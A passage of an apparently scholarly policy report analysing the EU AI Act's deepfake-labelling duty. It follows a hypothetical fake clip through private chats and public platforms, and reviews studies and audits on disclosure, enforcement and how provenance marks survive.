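Invitation links make it harder to tell private groups from public ones. *Group Chats, Public Platforms?* (Tona, Beckers and van de Geer, 2025), a study for the Dutch consumer and markets authority, compares a strict and a flexible reading of recital 14. The legal scholar Sara Eskens supports the strict one. She argues that a WhatsApp group stays private even if someone publishes its invitation link, because the administrator still controls access and the design of the service has not changed. Only a hosting service can be an online platform, and she also argues that group chats are not hosting services, since WhatsApp stores the messages only briefly in order to deliver them.

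The flexible reading is based on what a group does in practice, including how many people it reaches, how easily they can join and whether content stays available to newcomers. Tona and colleagues consider this closer to the Act's aims. They also report that Denmark warned during the negotiations about extremist groups reaching large audiences through apparently closed groups and channels.

The flexible reading is convincing for a link that lets in anyone who clicks on it, because no human decides whom to admit. It is much weaker for a group of several thousand people whose administrator approves every member, because Recital 14 treats a group as public "only where" admission is automatic, whatever the group's size.

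The classification affects how quickly a service must deal with complaints. Online platforms must prioritise notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations designated by national authorities to report illegal content. Other hosting services must have a procedure for notices but do not have to prioritise those from trusted flaggers. If Eskens is right, a group chat does not even have the duties of a hosting service.

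The European Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform on 26 January 2026 because of Channels, its public feature for sending updates to a broad audience (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Private messages and calls remain excluded. Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026) reports that Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, above the threshold for very large platforms. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had until mid-May 2026 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

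If a member of the neighbourhood group copies the clip to a WhatsApp channel, the clip moves from an unregulated part of the app to a heavily regulated one. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), which makes policy recommendations on online information, proposes tying legal duties to particular features, such as group forwarding and broadcast lists, instead of to broad categories of platform. That could fill the gap at the cousin's stage. Requiring the app to keep a file's mark when users forward it would be fairly easy to justify, because no one would have to judge what people send. Requiring the app to look for unmarked deepfakes in private groups would be far more intrusive.

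Social networks have a similar grey area. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that Facebook's designation as a very large platform left out private messages, but describes posts shared with only a few friends as a harder case.

Other EU laws define the public differently. In copyright, according to Tona and colleagues, the audience must be indeterminate and fairly large, though the minimum size is low and people can receive the work one after another. A circle of family or close friends does not count. The CJEU also found that patients who heard music played in an Italian dentist's waiting room were not a public, because they were too few and too closed a group. The neighbourhood group is more likely to be public under this test than under the Digital Services Act, because its members have few ties to one another.

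The European Commission borrows much of the copyright test to decide when AI-generated text on matters of public interest counts as published. Under paragraph 131, text is published if an indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, but not if access is limited to a small, closed group in a messaging app. Publication is a condition only for labelling text, so making Ana's clip public does not create a labelling duty for anyone.

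### Once the clip is on a public account

The group member who posts the clip publicly is not a deployer, for the same reason as the cousin. But because anyone can now see the clip, the member becomes a controller under the GDPR, and the mayor may also have a claim for defamation or the misuse of his image. If the member knows that AI made the clip, the platform's terms may require them to disclose it.

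The platform is not a deployer either, unless it used AI on the clip for its own purposes. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects it from liability for users' illegal content unless it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It can keep this protection even if it amplifies the content. According to Recital 22, recommending content based on users' preferences is not enough to show that a platform has specific knowledge of something illegal in it.

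The mayor could notify the platform that the clip is defamatory. Complaining about the missing label would not help him, because neither Ana nor the group member had to add one. Even if a professional had broken the labelling rule, scholars cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* doubt that the breach would require a platform to remove the content.

Very large platforms must also reduce systemic risks, and labels are one way to do so. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) points out that the Commission's election guidelines for these platforms recommend that a label stay on content when other people share it on the same platform. This would help only if the platform had already labelled Ana's clip, and the recommendation does not cover a copy that someone uploads to a different service.

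Platforms' reports to the EU suggest that they often respond to synthetic media in other ways. Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements in that category between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported removals, 19 million reported reduced visibility and only 1.4 million reported labels. These numbers show that removal is a common response, but they do not show how rare labels are, because they count statements rather than pieces of content and may omit labels that platforms did not report. Removing Ana's clip would stop new viewers from seeing it there, but would not tell the parents who had already watched it that the swimming pool was staying open.

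### Whether professional reuse revives the duty

A broadcaster or political party that chooses to show the clip to an audience is acting professionally, so one would expect the labelling duty to apply at this point, even if Ana was exempt.

Paragraph 12 of the guidelines best supports that result. In it, the European Commission includes the system's outputs in a deployer's responsibility and says that a deployer does not necessarily need technical control over the system. A party that chooses Ana's clip, cuts it into a campaign video and pays to promote it has a lot of control over the output.

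But the same paragraph also requires responsibility for the decision to deploy the system, and the party never made that decision. The test in paragraph 16 is authority over the use of the system to generate or manipulate the content. A company that commissions an advertisement but leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer, so it would be strange if a party became one by finding a finished clip online. Professional reuse alone therefore does not restore the duty.

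A professional can still acquire the duty by doing more than reusing the clip, for instance by using AI to give the mayor new words. It is less clear whether the duty would apply if the party made only a minor edit, such as using AI software to remove background noise. In paragraph 116, the Commission accepts that such a correction may not turn existing content into a deepfake, but Ana's clip was already one. Article 50(4) applies to deployers of systems that generate or manipulate content "constituting a deep fake", and a literal reading could include the party. A court might reject that reading, because the duty would then depend on whether the party removed the noise with AI or with older software.

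The broadcaster may still have to label the clip under other laws or professional codes. According to paragraph 17, labelling content does not make a broadcaster a deployer, so it can label the clip without taking on a deployer's duties under the AI Act.

### How the two exclusions combine

The private-use exemption exempts Ana from labelling the clip because she used the AI system privately, and paragraphs 16 and 17 exempt everyone who later spreads it because they did not use the system. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they allow the clip to reach millions of people without the AI Act ever having required anyone to label it.

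The result would be different if Ana had made the clip as a freelance video producer. Under paragraph 143, each new viewer should receive the disclosure by the time they first see the content. If the distribution chain is complex, under paragraph 12 the deployer is expected to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example through contracts with distributors. A broadcaster could then have a contractual duty to show the label. When a private person makes the clip, there is usually no label to preserve and no such contract.

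Complaints do not close the gap. Anyone, including a parent who cancelled swimming lessons because of the clip, can complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act. The authority could check whether the company behind the tool had marked the clip, but it would find no breach of the labelling duty.

The table assumes that Ana earns nothing and acts alone, and that nobody else alters the clip with AI. The AI Act does not require anyone in the table to label the clip. The last column applies a hypothetical labelling rule modelled on copyright, where each new communication to the public needs its own justification. Several entries are inferences.

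| Stage | Other duties in the EU | China's measures | A labelling rule modelled on copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the clip | The tool's provider must mark it | The tool's company must mark it and probably label it | No duty for Ana |
| She sends it to five relatives | Probably none | Probably none | None |
| The cousin forwards it to 200 people | He may become a controller | Uncertain | The cousin probably has to label it |
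| A group member posts it publicly | The member becomes a controller | The member must declare it, and the platform must check it | The member has to label it |
| The platform recommends it | The platform must act on illegal content it knows about and, if very large, reduce systemic risks | The platform should already have added a notice if it found signs of AI | The platform might take over the duty |
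| A broadcaster shows it on television | Media rules or professional codes may require a label | The duty to declare covers online publication only | The broadcaster has to label it |
| A party posts it in a campaign video | The party becomes a controller | The party must declare it | The party has to label it |

Most of the remaining EU duties protect the mayor or deal with illegal content. Only the systemic-risk rules and the broadcaster's own rules might lead to a label for viewers, and neither guarantees one for a clip about a small town's swimming pool.

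China's rules and the logic of copyright both place a duty on the person who widens the audience. This duty is hard on the group member, who may believe the clip is real. It is easier to defend for the broadcaster and the party, which can ask where a clip came from before using it and leave it out if nobody knows. EU lawmakers could require professionals to label deepfakes they knowingly republish. This would close the part of the gap hardest to justify, without requiring anything of Ana or her cousin.

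### Responsibility for a leak

Ana did not choose to publish the clip, and the AI Act does not make her responsible for what her cousin did. The guidelines suggest that she might not be responsible even without the private-use exemption, because the European Commission limits what it expects of professionals whose content spreads further than they planned.

Paragraph 13 exempts deployers outside the EU from the labelling duty if their content reaches the EU through channels they could neither foresee nor control. The duty applies if they direct or authorise its distribution there. Under a similar test, Ana would be responsible if she told her relatives to pass the clip on, but not if her cousin did so unprompted.

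Under paragraph 115, a deployer deciding whether content is a deepfake has to consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, given the distribution channels it intends to use. It does not have to allow for third parties spreading the content beyond that audience. The Commission's examples are a subscriber-only part of a website and a company newsletter, both of which people can easily copy. This partly answers the objection that forwarding is always foreseeable because people often share funny videos. It would be harsh to stop Ana from relying on the limits of her family chat when a company may do the same with its newsletter.

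These paragraphs support only an analogy. Paragraph 13 determines which foreign deployers the Act covers, and paragraph 115 helps define a deepfake. Neither is a general rule on leaks, and neither would prevent a national court from holding Ana liable under defamation law for what she sent her relatives.

Article 17(2) of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers personal data that has already spread. A controller who "has made the personal data public" and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person concerned wants them to erase any links to the data and any copies. According to the recital in Prighter's *Informing Other Controllers of the Exercise of Right to be Forgotten*, this duty is meant to strengthen the right to erasure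 online.

Ana has no duty to notify others after a leak, because her message to her relatives is exempt from the GDPR and she did not make the clip public. If she had posted it on a public account herself, she might have to notify others, even though the Commission would still exempt her from labelling it.

If the mayor is entitled to have the clip erased, the group member must delete the post and, because the member made the clip public, take reasonable steps to notify others who are using it, such as the party. The mayor may not be entitled to erasure, because Article 17(3) makes an exception where the processing is necessary for free expression. The member would have a stronger case for the exception if the clip were an obvious parody than if it were a fake announcement that the member presented as news.

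The duty to notify is also limited to other controllers, so the member does not have to contact a neighbour who has saved the clip for private use. The member may have no way of knowing who downloaded it. The notice concerns the mayor's request for erasure, so it does not have to explain that the clip is fake.

A labelling law could still borrow the idea by requiring anyone who learns that a clip they posted in good faith is a deepfake to correct the post and tell the groups where they shared it. That would be fairer than punishing the original mistake, and the correction would reach some of the people who had believed the clip.

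## Whether binding private individuals would change much

Requiring Ana to label her clip, or the group member to correct it, would help viewers only if private people make or spread much of the AI content that viewers see. People would also have to obey the rule, or an authority would have to be able to enforce it. The evidence on both points is patchy, and much of it comes from one platform, X.

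### How much viral AI content starts with private people

On X, volunteers can attach Community Notes to posts they consider misleading. A note becomes visible to everyone only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model that read the notes classified 6,024 of the posts, about 7%, as AI-generated.

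The accounts that posted AI content were newer and less often verified than the other accounts, and had fewer followers on average (596,041 compared with 881,884). Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that smaller accounts are disproportionately responsible for spreading AI-generated misinformation. But nearly 600,000 followers is still a lot for someone like Ana. A few very large accounts pull both averages up, so the typical account is probably much smaller, though we can't tell from the averages how small.

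A small account does not prove that the content's maker was a private individual. The account could belong to a freelancer, a campaign volunteer or a new business, and whoever runs it may have copied the picture from somebody else. A private hobbyist can also have a huge following, as Ana did with her fake council announcements. The study records who posted the content, but not who made it or whether the maker earned money from it.

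The posts' subjects are slightly more informative. About 19% of the AI posts were mainly entertainment, compared with 10% of the others, and the language model rated 77% of them as hard to believe, compared with 62%. That is consistent with people making jokes, but also with commercial accounts looking for clicks. The AI posts also received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views than posts on similar topics from similar accounts.

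*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, running to January 2026. It counted a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts as among all video posts. However, only 16% of the images and 13% of the videos were AI-generated. Most of the rest were real pictures and recordings with misleading captions, which a duty to label AI content would not affect.

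Neither study covers private chats, where Ana's clip began. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a draft paper by Garimella, examined messages that about 400 people in rural India had donated from their WhatsApp groups. Of more than 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, fewer than a dozen were recognisably AI-generated. They included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a meme about Gandhi. During India's 2024 election, BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* quoted Garimella's estimate that "maybe 1%" of the content the researchers had seen was AI-generated.

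These figures are old. Video tools were much weaker in 2023, and the volunteers were not a representative sample, so the share today could be far higher. The more durable finding may be that little of what people share in groups spreads far. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, collected 5.5 million WhatsApp messages from northern India in 2024. Only about 1% had the "forwarded many times" tag, which WhatsApp adds when a message is at least five forwards from its original sender. If AI content spreads similarly, a duty that applied as soon as someone made a clip would mostly cover clips that strangers never see.

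Some political AI content clearly comes from people with a professional interest in it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes Indian influencers who made flattering AI portrayals of the prime minister, and candidates who authorised AI versions of themselves. The Indian fact-checker BOOM linked 45 of its debunks to a coordinated deepfake campaign against prominent Indians, much of it after the country's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. A labelling duty for hobbyists would do little about such a campaign, because its organisers want to deceive people.

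The best evidence about motives comes from TikTok. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, covers 354 accounts that used AI tools to produce posts with little human effort. From 13 August to 13 September 2025, the researchers collected 43,798 AI-generated posts from these accounts. The posts had more than 4.5 billion views in total. Some account holders promoted health supplements, online courses or AI tools, and others sold merchandise.

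Anyone who regularly earns money this way is already a professional under the European Commission's economic-benefit test and must label any deepfakes, so ending the private-use exemption would change nothing for them. It would matter more for people who hope to earn money but have not yet. Only 129 of the 354 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's payment programme, and only 13% of their posts met its other conditions. An authority could argue that posting 11 times a day is part of a business even if it loses money, but the Commission does not clearly say so in its guidelines.

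Stanusch and colleagues chose these accounts because they specialised in AI content, so their study can't show what share of all viral AI content such accounts produce. None of the other studies separates private makers from professional ones either. Private individuals probably make some of the AI content that spreads widely, but there is no sound basis for claiming they make most of it.

### The Pope's puffer jacket

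One famous case did begin with a hobbyist. Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, used the image generator Midjourney to make a realistic picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket. He told BuzzFeed News that he just thought it would be funny. He posted it in a Facebook group for AI art and on Reddit. Other people then took it to Twitter, where it spread in March 2023 and many people, including the model Chrissy Teigen, mistook it for a photograph.

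Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, someone who did the same in the EU today would not have to label the picture, because he made it for fun. China's Article 10 would require him to declare that the picture was AI-generated when he posted it. But the first audience, in a group devoted to AI art, already knew that. A declaration on the original post would not have helped people on Twitter who saw a saved copy. A caption inside the picture might have helped them, if nobody had cropped it out.

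The case therefore shows that a private joke can deceive very many people, but it is weaker support for a duty on the person who made the picture. A duty on those who reposted it would have applied closer to the people it fooled. Some reposters, like the member of Ana's neighbourhood group, believed it was real.

### Whether people disclose AI content when asked

Platforms' own disclosure rules offer a rough test of whether binding private individuals would change much. *Drowning in AI Slop* brings together several audits from 2025, including two by AI Forensics and one by the researcher Kuipers.

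| Audit | Content examined | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI posts among top TikTok results for common hashtags | About half |
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI posts among top Instagram results for common hashtags | Under a quarter |
| AI Forensics, August–September 2025 | Posts by automated AI accounts on TikTok | Under half |
| Kuipers, 2025 | YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags | 52%, counting only platform labels |
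| Kuipers, 2025 | TikTok videos with AI hashtags | 38%, counting only platform labels |

Most of these disclosures came from the people who posted the content. On the automated TikTok accounts, about 30% of posts had a label from the creator, 12% had a disclosure in the caption, and 1% had a label from TikTok. Viewers in 2025 therefore depended largely on creators to disclose honestly. The later audit in *Drowning in AI Slop* found that platforms were adding a greater share of the labels by 2026.

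Stanusch and colleagues also found that about 10% of creators always labelled their AI content, 30% never did, and the rest did so only sometimes. The last group matters most for the argument about a legal duty, because they evidently know how to label a post and explaining the rule to them again would probably achieve little. They may leave labels off to keep their audience, since some studies in *Drowning in AI Slop* found that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label. The threat of a fine might change their behaviour if they thought anyone would impose it.

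It is harder to predict what Ana would do. She has no income to protect, which removes one reason to hide where her clip came from, but she also knows less about a platform's rules than someone who posts every day. A rule like China's, which requires people to use the platform's own labelling function, could also put many fairly honest users in breach. All the videos in Kuipers' sample already had an AI hashtag, so the people who posted them had given viewers some sign that AI was involved, even if they had not used the official label.

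Disclosure in the X data is much rarer. Chrysidis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the posts mentioned AI, although about 14% of their sample was AI-generated images and videos. Even if every mention came from an AI-generated post, only about one in 14 of those posts would have disclosed its origin. The sample probably understates how often users disclose, because volunteers have less reason to write a note on a post when the user has already said the picture is fake.

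Legal duties have not obviously done better so far. Between 2019 and 2025, 24 US states passed laws that require labels on AI-generated election content, mostly where it is "materially deceptive". These laws bind the general public as well as candidates. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. They checked 505 X posts whose images their detector had identified as AI-generated, and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. They found one disclosure on the campaign websites, a statement that the site contained AI-generated content.

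None of the 505 flagged images had a label, but some may not have needed one. When the researchers tested their detector on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones. It flagged only 6.1% of the candidates' images, so quite a few of the 505 could be ordinary photographs. Others may have been harmless illustrations or appeared outside the pre-election period when most of the laws apply.

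Gueorguieva and colleagues also compared how much AI content candidates produced with and without such a law in force, including laws that ban deceptive content outright, and found no overall difference. Federal candidates produced slightly less under these laws, while state and local candidates showed no detectable change. The researchers warn that this does not show what the laws caused. A law against deceptive content also gives candidates no reason to stop using AI for honest posters. Still, candidates are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, so if a labelling law has little visible effect on them, it probably would not have more on private individuals such as Ana's cousin.

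China is a better test case, because its duty to declare AI content has applied to ordinary users since September 2025. Chinese companies responded to the rules by introducing labelling tools, but this isn't evidence that users responded too. Counting undeclared AI posts on Douyin or Xiaohongshu before and after the rules took effect would be much more useful than any audit of a platform's terms.

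### Whether an authority could enforce the duty

Suppose the EU ended the exemption for public posts and Ana put her unlabelled clip on an anonymous account. An authority would have to find the post, show that the clip was made with AI, identify who ran the account, and prove that this person had generated the clip rather than copied it. The last step would be necessary because, under the AI Act as it stands, people who only pass content on are not deployers.

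*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* doubted in 2021 that market surveillance authorities could unmask users. It was discussing the Commission's first draft, and the law has changed since then.

The final Act avoids much of the problem by exempting private users. The authorities still have to deal with anonymous professionals, but no longer with everyone who makes a deepfake for fun. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, also standardised what an order must contain when it requires a platform to provide information about a user. It does not give any authority the power to issue such orders, so a market surveillance authority would still need that power from another law. The new marking duty helps to prove that AI made the clip, but it does not help to identify Ana.

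Even an authority with full powers would struggle with the number of cases. The AI posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample came from roughly 4,200 accounts, judging by the average of 1.44 such posts per account. The sample includes only posts that volunteers on one platform had noticed and agreed were misleading. An authority could not deal with most of this content by pursuing a few repeat offenders, as it might with spam. It would have to open thousands of small cases, many against people in other countries, or choose a handful as examples. Choosing examples could deter others, but it would also give officials a chance to target their critics.

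Fines would also come too late for most viewers. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, volunteers typically took more than 11 hours to write the first note on an AI-generated video, and an investigation would take far longer. The parents who cancelled swimming lessons because of Ana's clip need a correction that day rather than a decision against her six months later. Community Notes can correct the clip without anyone having to identify her. But raters reached agreement on a note for only 36% of the AI-generated videos in the sample, so most of them would have had no visible note.

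Enforcement in private groups would also mean reading family chats, and WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Garimella warns governments not to weaken encryption in response to AI-generated content. The warning seems justified given how little such content the WhatsApp study found, and probably would be even if the share had grown tenfold. A duty limited to public posts avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover the clip while it is still moving between private groups.

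Platforms can enforce a disclosure rule more easily because they can label or remove a post within hours, without knowing the user's real name. A legal duty on Ana would then mainly give platforms a reason to take their own rules seriously. Lawmakers could do that more directly by placing a duty on the platforms.

### What American courts have said about labels

US courts have considered whether the state may make ordinary speakers label deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. He described it as a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that description. California passed two laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

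One of the laws, AB 2839, restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content by anyone, including private individuals. It allowed parody and satire only with a label. On 2 October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law while the case continued. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to protect elections. The judge found that it probably was not, since people could answer false speech with more speech, and victims could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.

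The judge objected more specifically to the label's size. The law required its text to be at least as large as any other text in the video, and he found that on Kohls's video it would have filled the whole screen. A label that large would have obscured the joke. He left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content, which suggests that the size of the burden mattered to him as well as the compelled speech itself. In August 2025 he held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

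The same month, he struck down the other law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. This time his reason was that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and a state cannot override it. Moving the duty from individuals to platforms therefore does not solve the legal problem in the United States, even if it makes enforcement easier.

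Minnesota's law is harsher than California's. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake in the period before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the purpose is to harm a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged this law too. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, without deciding whether it violated free speech. She found that Kohls had no standing to sue, because a video he openly labelled as parody was not the kind of realistic fake that the law covered, and that Franson had waited too long after the law passed to ask for an emergency order. X brought its own challenge to the law in April 2025.

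The Minnesota decision gives people like Ana an incentive to label their jokes, since an honest label may keep them outside the law. The California decisions are a warning to lawmakers not to dictate a label that ruins the joke. European courts would not apply the same test, and the AI Act already avoids the worst of California's problem by requiring lighter disclosure for evident satire. In the United States, a bill that Congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 is less intrusive. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it would let people mark simulated video or audio of candidates with a small "AI" symbol, like the copyright symbol, instead of a written disclaimer. A symbol that small would leave room for the joke, but a judge who rejects compelled labels in principle might still object.

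## Whether marks and labels survive the spread, and what viewers infer when they are missing

If nobody has to label Ana's clip of the mayor, a mark from the video tool might still help warn strangers, but only if the mark stays in the file as it spreads and the platform reads it and shows a label. Tests from 2026 suggest this works more often than not when a file goes straight from a popular AI tool to a platform. It is much less certain for a clip that starts in a family chat.

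### Three causes of a missing label

Suppose one of the parents sees the clip on a public account without a label. There are three likely causes.

| Cause | How it could happen to Ana's clip | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exemption | Ana made the clip privately, so she did not have to label it | Lawmakers, or Ana by choice |
| Technical loss | The tool marked the file, but the mark disappeared on the way to the platform | The companies behind the tool and the apps |
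| Platform failure | The file still had its mark, but the platform did not read it or show a label | The platform |

These causes can combine. Because of the exemption, the clip has no label when Ana sends it, and if its mark is then lost, the platform has nothing to read. The parent can't tell any of this from the post, because a genuine recording of the mayor would have no label either. But lawmakers need to know the cause, because ending the exemption would not fix a platform that ignores marks, and a stricter duty to read marks would achieve little if they were already gone.

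### What four platforms labelled in August 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit by Bram Rijsbosch and four colleagues. At the end of August 2026, they collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words related to the systemic risks that large platforms must manage under EU law, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five words related to AI, such as "deepfake". They used new accounts and took the posts each platform recommended.

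Three of the researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand, 125 from each platform. They used the European Commission's July guidelines to decide which ones were deepfakes, and counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a platform label. That figure includes any labels users added through the platform's menu, so the platforms' automatic systems may have labelled fewer.

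The 59 deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. They came from both kinds of search, so these figures do not show how many people saw the unlabelled deepfakes on risk topics.

The 33% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 43 deepfakes, and the true share for posts of this kind could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. Two people looking at the same post agreed on whether it was a deepfake about 84% of the time before they discussed it. The researchers probably also missed the most convincing fakes, since five posts that they had not classified as AI-generated had an AI label. And because they chose the search terms themselves, the result does not describe these platforms as a whole.

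A label can also exist without most viewers seeing it. Instagram and YouTube place some labels only in the description of a post, one or two clicks away. In the full set of posts, 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube were not directly visible. The researchers found a sign in the picture itself, such as the logo of an AI tool, in 31 of the 141 posts that AI or 3D software had produced, but in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. A parent who doesn't know that Gemini is Google's AI system wouldn't realize from the symbol that AI was involved.

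### Test uploads with known marks

On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, to find out how the platforms detect AI content. They posted the videos on all four platforms and the images on all but YouTube, then checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

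Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, had run a similar test in March 2026. It posted more than 200 images and videos, made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, to five platforms.

| Platform | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | Indicator, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 uploads (82%) | 15 of 105 images (14%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
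| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |
| LinkedIn | Not tested | 67% |
| Pinterest | Not tested | 67% |

The September test is especially useful for separating technical loss from platform failure, because the researchers checked each file for marks before posting it. Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable signal. The other two, both from the tool Luma, account for seven of the uploads. Of the remaining 52 uploads, the platforms labelled 34, or 65%. They added no label to the other 18, although those files had a mark when the researchers posted them.

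Whether platforms labelled a file depended heavily on the tool that made it. They labelled Gemini's files in all seven uploads, but Kling's in only one of seven. Kling uses a different kind of metadata from the C2PA standard, and the standard C2PA checking tool could not read it. Some apparent platform failures therefore happen because toolmakers and platforms have not agreed on a format.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, found the same problem behind Indicator's results. In March, Instagram seemed to read IPTC's metadata field for AI content but not C2PA, while LinkedIn read C2PA but not the IPTC field. Pinterest read the IPTC field and the simpler form of C2PA that OpenAI used, but not the form Google used. IPTC recommends that AI tools include both kinds of metadata in every file, which would be an easy improvement.

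Platforms seem to be getting better at labelling. Indicator ran its first audit, of 516 posts, in October 2025, and by March every platform except Instagram was labelling a larger share. Instagram's share rose from 14% to 82% by September, but part of that rise may come from differences between the tests. The September test used more tools and far fewer files, and some of Instagram's labels may have appeared only in the description. However, Instagram labelled files from Google and OpenAI in September, so it has probably started to read the C2PA metadata that it seemed to ignore in March.

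YouTube now does more than read marks. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that it was introducing a system to detect AI in videos whose creators had not disclosed it. The system may explain why YouTube labelled a Luma video in September that had no machine-readable mark. Creators can remove a label they consider wrong, unless YouTube's own AI tools made the video or its metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated. The rule is sensible, but it also lets someone who wants to deceive viewers remove a correct label if the video has no mark.

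The two tests came before 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's grace period for older AI systems ended, so more files may have marks now. The tests also used files straight from the tool that made them, which are the easiest to recognise. A clip that has passed through several phones may be harder to recognise.

### What happens to a mark after upload

The researchers also downloaded their test posts where they could, to see which signals would remain in a video that someone saved to post elsewhere. Most of the original signals were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read survived.

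Ana's neighbours could therefore still identify a copied clip if it came from one of those companies. Other AI tools may offer no way to check. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. The free detectors promised in the EU's Code of Practice were evidently not all available yet.

When TikTok labelled a post, it seemed to consistently add its own signal to the file, so the next platform could recognise a downloaded copy. YouTube did this for some posts, and the other platforms largely did not. If every platform copied TikTok, a clip could gain a mark as it spread instead of losing one. This would not depend on whether Ana was exempt, or on whether the person who reposted the clip knew it was fake.

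### Messaging apps and the loss of marks

Ana's clip passes through two chats before anyone posts it publicly, and neither the September researchers nor Indicator tested that route. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents are allowed to do, mentions in passing that messaging platforms strip C2PA metadata but does not test them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports more generally that screenshots and most ways of uploading a file remove this metadata. Many private clips therefore probably lose their signed metadata before they become public, but this is an inference. Researchers could test it directly and fairly easily by sending marked files through the main apps, using each app's sharing options, and checking which marks arrive.

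Watermarks should survive better than signed metadata. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, a watermark can contain a pointer to that metadata, so a platform can look up the record if the file has lost it. A platform can also find the record without any change to the file by using a digital fingerprint, a code that software calculates from the content and compares with a register.

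*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested how well 12 watermarking and 35 fingerprinting methods recognise altered copies. At least one of the two approaches succeeded for 69% of the image copies. Fingerprints recognised more audio and watermarks more video, and the two failed on different files, which supports using both. However, adding a watermark changed 62% of the images so much that one type of fingerprint no longer matched, so a company that uses both may need to calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

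The 69% is not an estimate of how many marks survive a family chat, because the benchmark included deliberate attacks, which Ana's relatives would have no reason to attempt. The researchers also tested only openly available methods, so a commercial watermark such as Google's SynthID may perform differently.

Even if marks on AI content were perfect, viewers could not draw conclusions from a missing one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that missing metadata is a reason for suspicion only if people apply provenance tools to all content, including genuine recordings. Most phones and cameras would have to sign their videos, and most apps would have to preserve the signatures. Until then, a video of the mayor without metadata could be Ana's joke or a real announcement filmed on an old phone.

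### What platforms' own records leave out

Platforms' reports to the EU are an alternative to relying on a few hundred test posts, but their synthetic media records contain almost no information about TikTok or YouTube. About 98% of the records that Sekwenz counted came from Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that, of the four audited platforms, only Instagram and X seem to use the "synthetic media" category at all.

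These records are also a poor guide to Instagram's labeling. From January 2025 to September 2026, 99.97% of Instagram's records in this category concerned content it had removed or made less visible. Yet 34% of the Instagram posts in the August audit had an AI label, so Instagram is clearly adding many labels that the records don't include.

Sekwenz found that platforms had acted on their own initiative in 98% of the recorded cases, while notices from users and trusted flaggers played a marginal role. A parent's report about Ana's clip may therefore be unlikely to lead to a decision. The records also do not show that platforms acted *because* content was synthetic. A platform that removed a fraudulent advertisement with an AI-generated picture could have recorded it in this category too.

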